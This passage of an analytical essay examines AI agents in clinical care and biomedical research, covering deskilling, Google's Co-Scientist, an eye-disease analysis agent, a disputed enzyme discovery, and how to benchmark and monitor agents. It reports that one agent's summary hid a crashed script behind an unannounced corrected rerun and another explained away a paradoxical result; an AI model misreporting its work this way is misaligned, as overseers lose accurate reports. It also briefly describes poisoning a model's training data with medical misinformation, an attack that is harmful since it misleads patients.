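The share of errors that a reviewer catches may fall over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for factories and aircraft in "Ironies of automation" (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they couldn't automate. Taking over when something unusual happens requires more skill than normal operation, but the operator now gets less practice. The operator also has to watch a machine that nearly always works, and people are bad at staying alert when almost nothing happens.

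Escalation by confidence closely fits this description. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the agent handled the 272 clearer cases and passed doctors the 279 in which it was often wrong. A young doctor who never sees clear cases of appendicitis may find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

The best-known evidence of fading skills in medicine is a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The study compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done before the software was introduced and 22.4% of those done afterwards.

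Critics replied that the study compared different patients at different times, and that a heavier workload could also have lowered the rate. Each period also lasted only three months. Doctors used to the software may have paid less attention without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a long time, then have all of them work without it.

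Penda's results suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. The clinicians with the tool were making fewer mistakes before they saw its feedback, or at least writing notes that it flagged red less often. The difference between the two studies may arise because a Penda clinician has to write down a decision before seeing the model's feedback, whereas the colonoscopy software marks the growth while the doctor is still looking for it. Neither study tested this explanation, but a hospital could easily have doctors record their own diagnosis before they open the agent's.

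Kantor suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight", because today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread and their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do. If he is right, an agent that is safe with today's reviewers could become less safe even if its software doesn't change. In the example above, if reviewers caught 45.5% of errors instead of 80%, more than twice as many errors would reach patients.

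## Agents in biomedical research

A research agent produces a hypothesis, a data analysis or a plan for an experiment. A mistake in any of these does not immediately harm a patient, but it may go unnoticed for months, until another team fails to repeat the result. Anthropic's *agents in biology* gives the example of using the wrong genome build, the version of the reference sequence that geneticists use to number positions in DNA. An agent that looks up a position in the wrong build can retrieve a real but irrelevant stretch of DNA, which makes any conclusions it draws from that stretch worthless.

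Supervisors also find it harder to judge an agent's work in research than in a clinic. A senior doctor generally knows what a good workup for abdominal pain looks like, but sometimes nobody knows the answer to a research question. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* mentions the diabetes drug metformin, whose main target in the body is still uncertain decades after its development. Supervisors therefore have to check the agent's answer against a laboratory measurement or the data itself.

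### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that proposes research hypotheses. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language and can add ideas, constraints and criticism at any time. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which every agent ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

| Agent | Job |
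|---|---|
| Supervisor | Turns the goal into a queue of tasks and divides computing time among the other agents |
| Generation | Searches the literature, simulates debates between experts and proposes hypotheses |
| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for errors and novelty, much as a journal's referee would |
| Ranking | Runs a tournament between hypotheses |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates |
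| Evolution | Combines, simplifies and rewrites the leading hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Finds recurring faults and adds advice to the other agents' instructions |

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players will recognise. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses, after a simulated debate if both are near the top, and picks a winner. In the usual version of Elo, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

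$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R is a hypothesis's rating. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time, so it gains few points if it wins and loses many if it doesn't.

Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer Co-Scientist ran. But Gemini both generates the hypotheses and judges the tournament that sets the ratings, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses scored higher with Gemini as judge. Human experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three plain models on 11 goals, and Co-Scientist got the best average rank, 2.36 out of 4. Random ranking would average 2.5 and, with only 11 goals, would produce 2.36 or better about 40% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues rightly call for larger studies. They also report that two newer reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, had competitive Elo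 ratings while using far less computing.

When the researchers examined each agent's contribution, they found that web search mattered for the reflection agent because it prevented hypotheses that seemed new only because they were implausible. However, the system could search only open literature, and negative results often go unpublished, so it may propose an idea that a laboratory has already tried and abandoned.

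### What the laboratory tested and what people chose

Gottweis and colleagues took some of the hypotheses to the laboratory. Most of the experiments concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

| Task | Choice made by scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Oncologists picked 5 from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 3 of 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia | Experts reviewed the list and picked 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
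| New targets for treating liver scarring | Experts picked 3 top-ranked hypotheses | Drugs against 2 of the 3 targets reduced scarring in miniature lab-grown livers |
| How certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species | A research group posed a question it had already answered but not yet published | The top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's answer |

These are good results for a first test, but they can't show how much Co-Scientist contributed. Oncologists chose only 5 of the 30 leukaemia candidates for testing, and three worked. If 18 of the 30 would have worked, five chosen at random would also be expected to yield three successes. If only six would have worked, the oncologists' choices tripled the success rate, from 20% to 60%. A fair comparison would also include drugs that oncologists had picked without the system, since many drugs can kill cancer cells in a dish.

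KIRA6 was the only success among the drugs with no earlier evidence. It halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the same effect in a line of non-leukaemia cells took 180 nanomolar. That 18-fold gap is promising, but two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to affect them would harm the non-leukaemia cells first. Binimetinib, the most potent of the existing drugs, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with heavily pretreated patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment, an idea that can't be tested in cell lines.

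In the bacterial example, the scientists supplied the question, and they knew that it had an answer worth finding. Co-Scientist reached that answer in two days from minimal background information, which is impressive, but a scientist choosing among a hundred open questions doesn't know in advance which ones will lead to a worthwhile answer.

In all these cases, laboratory testing was the last step. People used the results to decide which hypotheses to keep, but did not feed them back into Co-Scientist for another round. Gottweis and colleagues describe learning from experiments as future work. A system that did so would include the laboratory, so a slow or unreliable assay would make the agent worse at choosing its next hypothesis.

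### Good plans and wrong code

Many medical studies analyze existing records instead of running an experiment. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a published study of this kind, so they knew what the results should be. The data covered 12 years of treatment at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for 7,802 eyes with wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision.

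The researchers tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three harnesses: an ordinary chat; Claude Code, which writes and runs programs; and Cowork, which has the most freedom. Depending on the task, the model had to propose research questions from the data, write and carry out its own analysis plan from a general aim, or carry out a detailed plan that the researchers had written. They ran each combination of harness and task three times, for a total of 27 runs.

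The agent chose suitable methods in all nine of its plans, including Cox regression, which estimates how a factor such as starting vision changes the rate at which patients reach an outcome. Its code was less reliable. In seven of the nine runs with its own plan, the agent analysed 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978, because it used a strict inequality (for example, "less than" instead of "less than or equal to"), which excluded the 184 eyes exactly on the boundary. The code ran without an error message, and the median times to each outcome were practically the same with or without those eyes.

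Better plans did not always lead to better code. One of the two best plans excluded the number of injections from the regression, but the agent's program included it. The least specific plan led to the right number of eyes and nearly the right result.

A detailed plan from the researchers largely fixed the boundary error. According to the paper's text, every completed run then had the right number of eyes, although its table lists 5,809 for one of the eight. The plan also excluded the number of injections and explained why, but all eight runs included it. The main result was still about right in four runs. In the others, reading five more letters on the eye chart at the start appeared to raise the rate of reaching good vision by 22% to 26%, instead of the correct 43%.

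Repeating the analysis in Claude Code would not have exposed the boundary error, because all three runs produced the same figure, 5,794. Zhang and colleagues' method, which escalates emergency cases when repeated runs disagree, would not have flagged this result. Comparing harnesses would have worked better, since two of the three Cowork runs produced the correct number. When the researchers asked for the published figure in separate sessions, the model gave it correctly as 5,978, perhaps with the help of web search, but it had not checked its own output against that figure.

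Wu and colleagues want an expert to check the formulas, the boundaries and the model's measured accuracy before anyone reports the results. Software could do much of this checking.

| Error | Code check that could catch it | Work left for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 184 eyes left out | Run the program on an invented eye that lies exactly on the boundary | Decide which side of the boundary it belongs on |
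| Injections included against the plan | Compare the variables in the formula with those in the plan | Decide whether to exclude them in the first place |
| One run split the follow-up into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which inflated the model's measured accuracy | Compare the row count with that of a second program | Find out which program is right |
| A script crashed, and the summary reported a corrected rerun without saying so | Match the summary to the log of the submitted script | Little |
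| No run tested the assumptions behind Cox regression | Refuse a result until the standard tests have run | Decide what to do when a test fails |
| One summary claimed that better starting vision led to a shorter period of good vision | A rule about the expected direction, if someone has written one | Notice that the claim makes no medical sense |

The last error is the most worrying, because the agent noticed that the result was paradoxical and explained it anyway. Another summary wrongly stated that one drug restored vision better than its competitor. Of the 17 summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor faults, and these two had serious ones.

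Published work can be a flawed answer key. Wu and colleagues found that the original analysis also violated some of the untested assumptions and ignored the grouping of the data by patient. The agents copied both faults. They were able to run the standard checks, but the workflow had not required them to. When the researchers later told them to run the checks, they did so in 17 of 18 runs.

This was a small study with one model and a clean dataset, but it gives a reason to look closely at how researchers say they supervise such agents. *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer* reports that its author used Claude Code to help write the analysis, made every analytical decision personally and compared every reported figure with the program's output. That comparison catches copying errors, which were rare in Wu and colleagues'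 runs, but not a wrong formula, because the output would be wrong too. The author also published the code, so a statistician can at least look for such an error.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, compares the enzyme system to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that modern gene editing is based on. Biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

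Zhang Mengran's *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (2026), published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a search of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, that started from a single prompt. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for 21 hours and narrowed nearly 200,000 of these enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. One agent noticed evenly spaced repeats in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. It compared the repeats with known families, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review. Human scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In late October, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown.

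*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, argues that the discovery depended on the model itself. A conventional search program looks for features listed in advance, and nobody had listed these repeats. Human experts can spot such oddities, but not across databases of billions of proteins. The session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly in the sequence, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

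Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude made its CRISPR-like discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its unpublished research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

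Three explanations are possible, and each needs different evidence. The two groups may have found the same thing in nature independently, as Co-Scientist and the bacteriologists did. The Copenhagen work may have reached the model through its training, which only Anthropic's training records could rule out. Or people at Anthropic may have steered the search. To check that, the full prompt, any earlier trial runs and the reasons for choosing reverse transcriptases would matter more than the transcript of the successful session. Dated drafts from Copenhagen could show who made the finding first, but not how Claude reached it.

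The public record supports a narrower claim than "autonomously discovered". In that session, an agent picked out the repeats from raw sequence. People had chosen the enzyme family and written the prompt, and they reviewed the candidates and ran the experiments. Even by Anthropic's own account, then, the discovery required people, software and a laboratory. But the model took the step that made it a discovery, and a weaker model in the same harness might have missed the repeats. Rerunning the search with an older model would be a good test of this.

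### How the claim fares outside the clinic

The effect of the parts around the model is at least as clear in research as in the clinic. In Wu and colleagues' study, a detailed human plan raised the share of runs with the right number of eyes from two in nine to seven in eight with the same model. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that Biomni, an agent with a large library of biological tools and databases, scored about 85% on a genome-based diagnosis task, while Claude 4 Sonnet alone scored about 5%. As with GPT-4 and the tumour scans, much of that gap may come from access to information.

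In another example, Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, and two outside firms made and tested them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Claude worked with a 16,000-word protocol in the prompt, open-source design tools and many hours of computing, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. Other research tasks need far less support. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt. The model calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

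There is less evidence in biomedical research than in medicine that an agent's components interact. Wu and colleagues tested one model, and the Co-Scientist experiments used one generation of Gemini, so neither shows whether a different model would gain more or less from the same setup.

Testing every exact configuration of an agent matters less in research, at least when the agent proposes hypotheses. A drug that kills leukaemia cells does so whichever model proposed it. If each laboratory test costs c and a share p of the candidates work, finding one that works costs c/p on average. An agent that is right one time in three therefore triples the cost of a success compared with one that is always right. That may be acceptable for a cheap test on cells, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in an agent that prescribes antibiotics.

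A search also needs only one success, while a workup needs every step to be right. If an agent had a 10% chance of noticing the repeats each time it read the sequence, 20 independent readings would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding them. But copies of one model tend to share their errors, so if one copy can't recognise something, the other 949 probably can't either.

This tolerance for error depends on a fast and trustworthy test. Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking is relatively quick. An analysis of old patient records has no such test, and the claim about configurations applies to it about as strongly as in the clinic. If the mistaken drug comparison from Wu and colleagues' study had been a new result, no cell culture experiment would have exposed the error. The result could have reached a journal and then a guideline, where clinical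 agents would retrieve it as evidence.

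## How to test the whole system

Suppose two agents conclude that the 34-year-old woman has appendicitis. One orders a pregnancy test, sees that it is negative and asks for an ultrasound. The other orders a CT scan first and a pregnancy test an hour later. A test that scores only the diagnosis gives both agents full marks, although the second one risked exposing a fetus to radiation.

Most tests still score only the answer. A systematic review of 519 studies of language models in health care, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure and only 5% used data from real patient care. But an agent also leaves a record of its steps, so testers can measure much more than its answer.

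| What to measure | A fault that a correct diagnosis would hide | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of steps | The agent orders the CT scan before the pregnancy test | Compare the trace with a range of acceptable workups |
| Tool calls | It orders the same blood count three times | Count the calls with the right tool and correct values |
| Evidence cited | It cites a guideline for advice the guideline doesn't contain | Have experts check each claim against its source |
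| Recovery from faults | The allergy search fails, and the agent assumes she has no allergies | Make a tool fail on purpose and see what the agent does next |
| Escalation | It doesn't call a surgeon when her pain suddenly gets worse | Count missed and unnecessary handovers |
| Cost and time | It needs 40 blood tests and three hours | Add up the price of the tests, the computing and the minutes until treatment |

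### Scoring the steps

To score an agent's choice of tests, researchers need something to compare it with. Ferber and colleagues compared the tests that their agent MIRA ordered with those in the original hospital record, using the Tversky distance. If A is the set of tests the agent ordered and R is the set in the record, the version they used is

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cap R| + 2\,|A \setminus R| + |R \setminus A|}$$

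The factor of 2 makes an extra test count twice as much as a missing one. If the record contains ten tests and the agent orders eight, six of which are in the record, D is 1 − 6/(6 + 4 + 2 × 2), or 0.57. A perfect match would score 0. For blood tests, MIRA scored 0.61 and the board-certified physicians 0.78, so MIRA's longer lists consisted mostly of tests that the hospital had also run. For imaging, the scores were 0.51 and 0.63.

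An agent scores well on this measure by imitating the decisions made at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, whether or not those decisions were good. An equally good workup that differed from the hospital's would score badly.

The scoring rule alone can also decide a comparison. In the first version of the MIRA study, the agent correctly listed 94.6% of the drugs that patients were already taking, while the doctors listed 5.1%. In the published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer points out that doctors often write "continue home meds", which the researchers had counted as listing no drugs. The gap therefore measured how well MIRA followed its prompt, which told it to list every drug. After the researchers changed the rule and recruited board-certified physicians, those physicians differed from the record in only 11.5% of decisions. The researchers now describe this part of the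 study as a test of documentation, not of clinical performance.

For escalation, *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* proposes a score that weighs missed handovers against unnecessary ones:

$$U = u_{TP}TP + u_{TN}TN - c_{FN}FN - c_{FP}FP$$

TP is the number of cases the agent rightly escalated, TN the number it rightly didn't escalate, FN the number it should have escalated but didn't, and FP the number it escalated unnecessarily. Each u is a reward and each c a penalty. In an invented example, ten of 100 patients need a doctor. Agent A escalates nine of those ten and 20 of the others, while agent B escalates seven of the ten and two of the others. Suppose the rewards are zero, the penalty for an unnecessary escalation is 1, and the penalty for a missed one is c. Agent A's total penalty is then c + 20 and agent B's is 3c + 2, so A is better only if a missed escalation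 is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary one.

Clinicians have to make that judgement. A developer who sets the costs after seeing the results can choose costs that favour its own agent. The paper therefore requires testers to declare the costs in advance and have a clinical governance group review them.

### Three proposals and where they differ

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want agent benchmarks to cover clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and resource use, as well as the final answer.

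*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking* focuses more on what people may conclude from a score. Testers would have to label each result as evidence about a model, an agent or a simulated workflow, and nobody could use it to support a stronger claim. The paper's basic unit is a short episode with five parts. For the woman with abdominal pain, these might be the triage note, a later message that her pain has suddenly worsened, a list of permitted actions, a reference decision and a scoring guide. Two qualified people would write the reference decision independently, and a third would settle any disagreement. The paper contains no dataset or results, so it doesn't show how often the first two would agree.

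*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents in drug development and clinical trials, mainly addresses how much evidence a particular use requires. A company would first define the use and its risks, then put controls in place, test the agent's behaviour and document the results. It would examine the agent's trace as well as its output. It would need more evidence if the agent had more autonomy, if its actions were hard to reverse or trace, or if it could cause patients greater harm.

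They would judge an agent's autonomy by what it could do if a control failed, given its tools and passwords. Under this rule, if an agent's workflow allows it only to draft orders but its login would also let it place them, the company would have to treat it as an agent that can place orders.

The three proposals differ on whether to test resource use and human review. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues would score an agent's use of resources. The workflow paper excludes time saved and clinicians' workload, because a simulated episode can't measure them. It scores whether a handover contains the right information, but not what the doctor does with it. Burugupalli and colleagues treat the doctor's review as one of the controls, so the company has to test whether it works. Their rule is better for a system that relies on a doctor's approval, since doctors often miss a machine's errors.

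Clinical reasoning is also hard to score. Fan and colleagues would judge an agent by its actions, tool results and sources, because nobody can verify that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its decision. The written reasoning can still help a doctor find a mistake, but the order of the tests is stronger evidence.

VITAL itself has had little testing. Burugupalli and colleagues based it on 113 documents and interviews with 18 experts, and applied it to four examples from drug development. Twelve of the 13 authors work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or Nvidia. They acknowledge that someone still needs to check whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions about the same agent.

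### From exam questions to randomised trials

Testing usually starts with cheap, artificial tests and moves towards real patients.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | The model answers questions without tools | Whether it has the medical knowledge | Whether the agent will check the allergies or place the order |
| Tests of single parts | Testers check the guideline search or a dose calculator separately | Whether that part works | Whether the parts work together |
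| Simulation | The whole agent treats simulated patients | Complete workups, including dangerous ones | How real patients, staff and equipment behave |
| Silent running | The agent receives live hospital data, but nobody acts on its proposals | How it copes with today's records | What its own proposals would have led to |
| Supervised trial | Doctors review each proposal before it takes effect | How often they correct it and how long that takes | Whether patients do better than they would without it |
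| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the agent | Its effect on patients | Which part caused the effect, and whether very rare harms occur |

Testing the model alone is still useful, even though competence depends on the whole configuration. These tests are quick, and a hospital can use them to reject a weak model before building anything around it. They also help explain failures. Suppose an agent misses a pregnancy outside the womb. If the model names the condition when given all the facts at once, the agent probably failed to gather them. If the model still misses it, having the agent ask better questions won't help much.

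Some faults also lie in the model itself, and standard benchmarks can miss them. Fan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as uncorrupted models on standard benchmarks. Model tests should therefore include questions designed to expose such errors.

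Each part of a system can pass its own test while the system as a whole fails. The experts whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed gave the example of an agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's past recruitment. But if the handover between them omits how many patients each hospital can take now, the ranking is misleading. Only a test of the whole agent would find this fault. In a simulation, testers can repeat that test on the same patients with different models and harnesses.

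Silent running uses today's patients, who can't have appeared in the model's training data, and it exposes the agent to late results and half-finished notes. But it works better for a program that reads scans than for an agent. If the agent proposes an ultrasound and the doctors order a CT scan instead, the agent gets no ultrasound result and has to continue from the doctors' choice. It also can't ask the patient its own questions. Silent running therefore tests the agent's next step from each point the doctors reach, but not a complete workup.

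If doctors rarely correct the agent in a supervised trial, the agent may be right nearly every time, or the doctors may be approving its proposals without reading them. Independent experts would have to recheck some of the approved proposals to find out which.

Randomised trials need many patients even to detect fairly common problems. In the trial of AI Consult in Nairobi, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, more than the Nairobi trial had in both groups combined. It would need even more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients, as the Nairobi trial did.

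### The simulated patient in the MIRA study

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, so its reliability depends on their quality. MIRA's simulated patient is a language model that answers from the history in a real patient's record. If it gave inconsistent answers or revealed the diagnosis, the comparison between MIRA and the doctors would mean little. Ferber and colleagues checked for both problems unusually thoroughly.

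They reworded questions that MIRA and the doctors had asked and put them to a fresh copy of the patient with the same conversation up to that point. A physician compared 622 pairs of answers and found the content consistent in 99.4% of them. About 99% of the answers also agreed with the patient's record.

The researchers then examined all 933 conversations, in which MIRA and the two groups of doctors had each handled the same 311 cases. The patient never revealed a diagnosis or any other conclusion that a real patient would not have known on arrival. In 31 conversations, it mentioned earlier tests, as a real patient might. The researchers also tried 11 kinds of tricks to extract the diagnosis, each on 80 cases, and none of the 880 attempts succeeded.

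These checks show that the simulated patient is consistent and does not reveal the diagnosis, but they don't show that it is realistic. Real patients contradict themselves, and some mention the crucial detail only when a second doctor asks. Another reviewer in the *Peer Review File* called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" because its history came from a discharge summary written after the doctors had made the diagnosis.

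The researchers replied that nobody has an accepted measure of how clearly emergency patients speak. They cited a study in which patients spoke for about 12 seconds before someone interrupted them, and only about 20% completed their opening statement. So real histories also depend on the doctor's questions. But interruptions probably make a history less complete, so the study doesn't show that the simulated patient is realistic.

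The comparison may have favored MIRA, although the paper also argued that it was fair because MIRA and the doctors faced the same patient. Doctors learn to get a clear story out of a confused patient, and this skill helps little when the story is already clear. A clear history could therefore help MIRA more than it helps the doctors, which would be an interaction effect. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with vaguer patients.

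The nearest thing to such a test involved only MIRA. The researchers changed the patient's sex, made the patient very anxious, convinced of being healthy or convinced of having cancer, or had the patient speak only German or only French. They tried each change on 80 cases. MIRA's accuracy fell with all six changes, by between 1.2 points for anxiety and 10 points for the change of sex. Ferber and colleagues call this performance stable because no drop was statistically significant after they corrected for the six comparisons. But the margin of error for the change of sex runs from a loss of 2.5 to 17.5 points, and none of the eight medical conditions occurs in only one sex. A larger test might well confirm the drop.

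### Selected cases, instant results and AI judges

The first reviewer also objected that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates, whereas many emergency patients have several illnesses or vague symptoms. The researchers replied that they had used the eight labels only to select and score the cases. The cases still included the patients' other illnesses, some patients took more than 30 drugs, and MIRA treated one patient's dangerously high potassium as well as the main condition.

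This largely answers the objection about other illnesses, although treatment of those illnesses wasn't a main outcome of the study. It answers the objection about vague symptoms less well, because the study included only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department corresponded to the one at discharge. The researchers excluded the others because nobody could have diagnosed some of them from the first day's results, which is a fair reason when scoring diagnoses. But this also removed patients whose first diagnosis was completely different from the final one, and they may be the ones who most need a second opinion.

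The reviewer also objected that the simulation has no realistic delays or shortages for tests, and that it returns "N/A" for any test the original doctors hadn't ordered. The researchers defended "N/A" as safer than letting a language model invent a plausible result, which is what Microsoft's MAI-DxO study did. For a patient on 26 drugs, they argued, that model would have to understand how all the drugs and illnesses affect the result. That is a good argument, but "N/A" also gives the agent a hint, because it shows that the original doctors saw no need for the test.

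Their reply about time is less convincing. They pointed out that the software takes several seconds to return each result, but hospital patients can wait hours, and a doctor may have to decide whether to start an antibiotic before the laboratory has finished. The reviewer suggested having a clinician play the part of the hospital's software and introduce delays and shortages, which the researchers considered a separate study. A test can include some of this pressure, as Yuan and colleagues' simulated shift did by having patients compete for beds.

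The reviewer also worried that GPT-4o was judging itself, because it ran both MIRA and the programs that scored MIRA's diagnoses, procedures and adherence to guidelines. AI judges can prefer their own style, favour longer answers or be swayed by the order of the answers, as Fan and colleagues note. In response, a board-certified physician checked every kind of AI judgement, and a surgeon agreed with all the decisions about matching procedures. Agreement was high, and the errors favoured neither MIRA nor the doctors.

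The disagreements had no consistent direction, which is more reassuring than the high agreement. If a judge is wrong about 4% of an agent's answers, always in the agent's favour, the agent gains four percentage points, which is enough to win a close comparison. For many other measures, such as laboratory tests and drug doses, the researchers used fixed rules instead of AI judges.

The last objection was that GPT-4o might have seen the cases before. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, which any researcher can use after completing training and signing an agreement. Ferber and colleagues think the records probably weren't in GPT-4o's training data, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose the sources of that data. They now say that MIRA's scores may be an upper bound. Unlike the patient's clear history, any overlap could have helped only MIRA.

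The reviewer suggested testing several thousand more cases, including some from outside MIMIC-IV. The researchers declined, partly because similar studies had used fewer than their 574 cases. A few hundred recent records from another hospital would have checked for overlap better than thousands more from the same database.

### How many cases rule out a rare harm

MIRA's safety review found no serious drug interaction in 56 patients, and the second reviewer considered this too small a test for an autonomous agent. As with the 20 patients in the cancer study, a clean result leaves room for a fairly high true rate. The highest rate p that would still produce a clean result in n patients 5% of the time is

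$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 56 patients, p is 5.2%. In an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day, this would mean about ten serious interactions a day. The study doesn't suggest that MIRA is that dangerous, but 56 clean cases can't exclude it. Solving for n gives the number of patients needed for a lower limit:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

| Highest rate still compatible with a clean result | Patients needed, all without a serious interaction |
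|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one patient in the series has a serious interaction, a limit of 0.1% requires about 4,700 patients instead of 2,995. Checking 2,995 cases at ten minutes each would take a physician 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

In reply to the reviewer, the researchers checked the drugs MIRA had newly prescribed in all 311 cases of the comparison and found no severe errors. If this larger check was as thorough as the first, it lowers the upper limit on the rate of severe errors in new prescriptions to just under 1%.

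Testers need far fewer cases if they choose patients who could come to harm. Suppose 2% of patients take a drug that interacts dangerously with the usual treatment. To keep the failure rate from this interaction below 0.1% of all patients, the agent must fail with fewer than 5% of those who take the drug, and 59 cases without a failure are enough to show that. This method works only if the testers know how common such patients are and choose typical ones. Testers also still need a long series of ordinary patients to find dangers that nobody thought of.

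### The evidence so far

Reviews vary widely in how many studies of medical agents they count. Fan and colleagues provisionally included 557, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) found 43, and Collaco and colleagues included only seven.

Most of the difference comes from how the reviews define an agent. Fan and colleagues accepted any system that worked towards a goal in several steps and had at least one agent-like feature, such as using a tool or keeping a memory. Njei and colleagues required a language model that plans, remembers, uses tools and corrects itself. They excluded systems that only retrieve documents without deciding what to do next. Collaco and colleagues also used a restrictive definition. Fan and colleagues kept 84% of the reports they assessed for eligibility, while Njei and colleagues kept 13%.

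The search dates also matter because the field is growing quickly. Njei and colleagues searched until December 2025, and Fan and colleagues until July 2026. Of the 43 studies in the smaller review, 36 appeared in 2025.

All three reviews found little testing in real care, however strictly they defined an agent. The 557 studies relied mainly on benchmarks, simulations and old records. Njei and colleagues found few pilots in clinics, and the studies they reviewed rarely reported safety or patients' health.

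The completed trials that come closest to testing an agent in practice all tested something narrower, and none had an agent choose and order a real patient's tests. AI Consult's randomised trial had real patients, but the tool only commented on clinicians' decisions. Fan and colleagues list a randomised, double-blind study of Google's AMIE in which actors played the patients. They also mention an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease that researchers evaluated in primary care, but it follows one fixed path to one diagnosis.

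## Approval, monitoring and responsibility after deployment

Even a randomised trial tests only one configuration, and few hospitals keep a configuration for long. The supplier releases a new model, an engineer rewrites the prompt, the pharmacy changes its stock, or a second hospital buys the agent. If competence depends on the configuration, each of these changes weakens the earlier evidence, some far more than others.

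| Change | What it could alter | Sensible retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost anything, including the format of tool calls and when the agent stops asking questions | The whole agent on a full set of simulated patients, then a supervised start |
| Rewritten prompt | Which steps the agent takes and when it calls a doctor | The same simulated patients |
| New tool | The agent's choice among all its tools | Cases that need the new tool and cases that don't |
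| New edition of a guideline | Advice on that subject | Cases on that subject, and a check that searches no longer return the old edition |
| Another hospital | Records, local rules, staff and equipment | Silent running on local data, then a supervised start |
| Corrected spelling mistake | Probably nothing | Automatic checks |

The size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. In Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues' emergency simulation, for example, a new program for comparing diagnoses was enough to make the agent handle more cases itself.

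### One model update

Suppose the hospital treating the woman with abdominal pain wants to replace only its agent's model. It tests the old and new versions on the same 500 simulated patients. The old version completes an acceptable workup for 450 of them and the new one for 460.

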